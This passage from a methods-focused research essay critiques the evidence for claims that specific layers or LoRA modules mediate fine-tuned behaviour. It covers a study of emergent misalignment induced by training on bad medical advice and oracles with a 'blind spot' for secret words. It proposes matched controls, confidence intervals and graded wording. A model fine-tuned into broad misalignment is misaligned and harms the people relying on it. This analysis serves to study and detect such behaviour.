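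A similar problem affects their comparison of different bases from a shared checkpoint. The learned basis gave the best results for every combination of model and benchmark they tested, and they conclude that the choice of output directions causes differences in later training. However, a random basis can't represent the update the adapter had already learned, so a run that switches to one loses most of that learning and has only the remaining training steps to recover it.

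The most relevant experiment ranks all the directions by the effect of removing each one, then compares the top 16 or 32 with matched random subsets. The top-ranked subsets did better, most clearly for the Qwen model on two of the maths benchmarks. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the ranking and the comparison use different questions, and whether the subsets' contributions to the output match in size.

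Even with both conditions met, two seeds for each case would be too few to support a claim about trained adapters in general. Suppose the top-ranked subset beat the random ones by 4 points with one seed and 6 with the other. The average is 5 and the standard error is 1, but with only two values the 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average, from −7.7 to 17.7. It is plausible but not established that a few directions account for most of an adapter's effect.

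### Nine rank-one modules

Training fewer modules can also make the problem easier. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by training only nine rank-one modules. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

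"Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment" estimated a direction for misalignment from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing that direction also suppressed misaligned answers in models fine-tuned with larger adapters and on other datasets. The study meets the requirement for separate data unusually well because it chose the direction on one model and tested it on others.

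The experiment tests activations, though, so it doesn't show which modules produce the direction. To investigate that, Soligo and colleagues studied the single number that each rank-one module computes from its input. They concluded that six of the nine modules contribute to general misalignment and two to misalignment in the domain of the training data. Successfully removing a shared direction can't establish this division, because several modules may write to the same direction.

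Nine modules have only $2^9 = 512$ combinations of on and off, so a researcher could test them all, including every knockout and keep-only test, and measure every interaction. If the division into specialised and general modules is right, switching off the two specialised modules should reduce bad medical advice and leave misalignment on other topics nearly unchanged. Switching off the six general ones should reduce both. Each group would still need a control of equal size.

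### The mediation claims compared

The table applies the joint rule to the main claims about location in the five studies.

| Claim | Evidence in favour | What is still needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates in layers 18 to 23 mediate an oracle's blind spot | Clean knockout, same direction for all five words | Matched control with an interval, other readouts, separate data | Not established |
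| MLP blocks pass on most of the change that LoRA makes | Shares above 62% at two ranks when adapter-off outputs replace normal ones | A reference from the same intervention | Not established |
| LoRA stored what it learned in the MLP weights of that model | None | – | Evidence against, because these weights have no modules |
| One module causes the gap between intended and actual gains | Modest overlap in a few upper layers | Larger effects for a positive claim, or a margin and intervals for a negative one | Not established |
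| A few late output directions carry most of an adapter's effect | Exact conversion, better results than random subsets | More seeds, random projections of equal size, adapters in other layers | Not established |
| Six of nine rank-one modules contribute to general misalignment | A shared direction that works across models | Knockouts of each group with matched controls | Not established by removing the direction |

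### How strict the rule should be

Meeting the joint rule takes a lot of compute if it requires training new adapters. Each of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles takes about 18 hours to train on a single graphics card. Five more seeds for each of the five words would mean 25 training runs and about 450 hours, which may be too much for a small group. Expecting this of every study that reports an interesting knockout would be unreasonable.

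Much of the missing evidence would take far less compute than training more adapters. Testing 20 random updates of equal size on five words, with 20 sets of activations per word, would take 2,000 short runs of the oracle and no training. The control suggested earlier, switching off layers 18 to 23 in the oracle trained on the unmodified model, would take only another 100 runs, plus 100 with no layers switched off. A researcher with limited compute can start with these controls and train more adapters only if the effect survives them.

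A more serious objection is that the rule rejects many true claims, probably more often for some behaviours than for others. A behaviour concentrated in three modules produces large, easily detected effects, while one spread over 100 modules produces small effects that can rarely be distinguished from zero, even though every module contributes. If researchers published only the claims that passed, the literature would make fine-tuned behaviour look more localized than it is.

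Results that do not establish an effect are still worth publishing with their estimates and intervals, because they can be combined. Suppose three studies each measure a specific effect of 5 points with a standard error of 3. Each 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 10.9, so none of the studies establishes the effect. If they measured the same thing independently, combining them gives a standard error of 1.7 and an interval of 1.6 to 8.4, which excludes zero. All three studies must report their numbers for this to work, and the combined estimate is biased if studies with smaller estimates stay unpublished.

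Researchers doing exploratory work don't yet know where to look, so they have to try many modules and readouts and can't name them all in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its statistical framework for this reason. Screening six ranges of layers with 20 sets of activations each is a sensible way to find a candidate, but reporting the screen in the same causal language as a confirmed result is a problem.

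A rule with only three verdicts also loses information, since a claim that lacks one condition gets the same label as one that lacks four. Researchers can deal with this by matching the strength of their wording to that of their evidence. The table shows how the wording of the oracle claim could change as favourable results accumulate.

| Evidence so far | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A knockout with no control | Switching off the updates in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word in five oracles |
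| A matched control as well, with an interval for the difference | It raised the probability more than other changes of the same size did |
| Agreement from generated answers and tests on other prompts | The updates make these oracles less likely to name the secret word |
| New seeds and words, with the layers fixed beforehand and the method tested on planted modules | Updates in these layers mediate the blind spot in oracles trained this way |

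Researchers lose little by using weaker wording, because others can still follow up the finding. Bersia and Gaintseva use both stronger and weaker wording. In the main text, they call the knockouts "causal evidence that anti-reading is mediated by" the updates around the middle-to-late layers (anti-reading is their name for the blind spot). In their limitations section, they write that the same experiments partially restore recovery of the word and don't determine the exact computation responsible, which is much closer to what 20 sets of activations per word can support.
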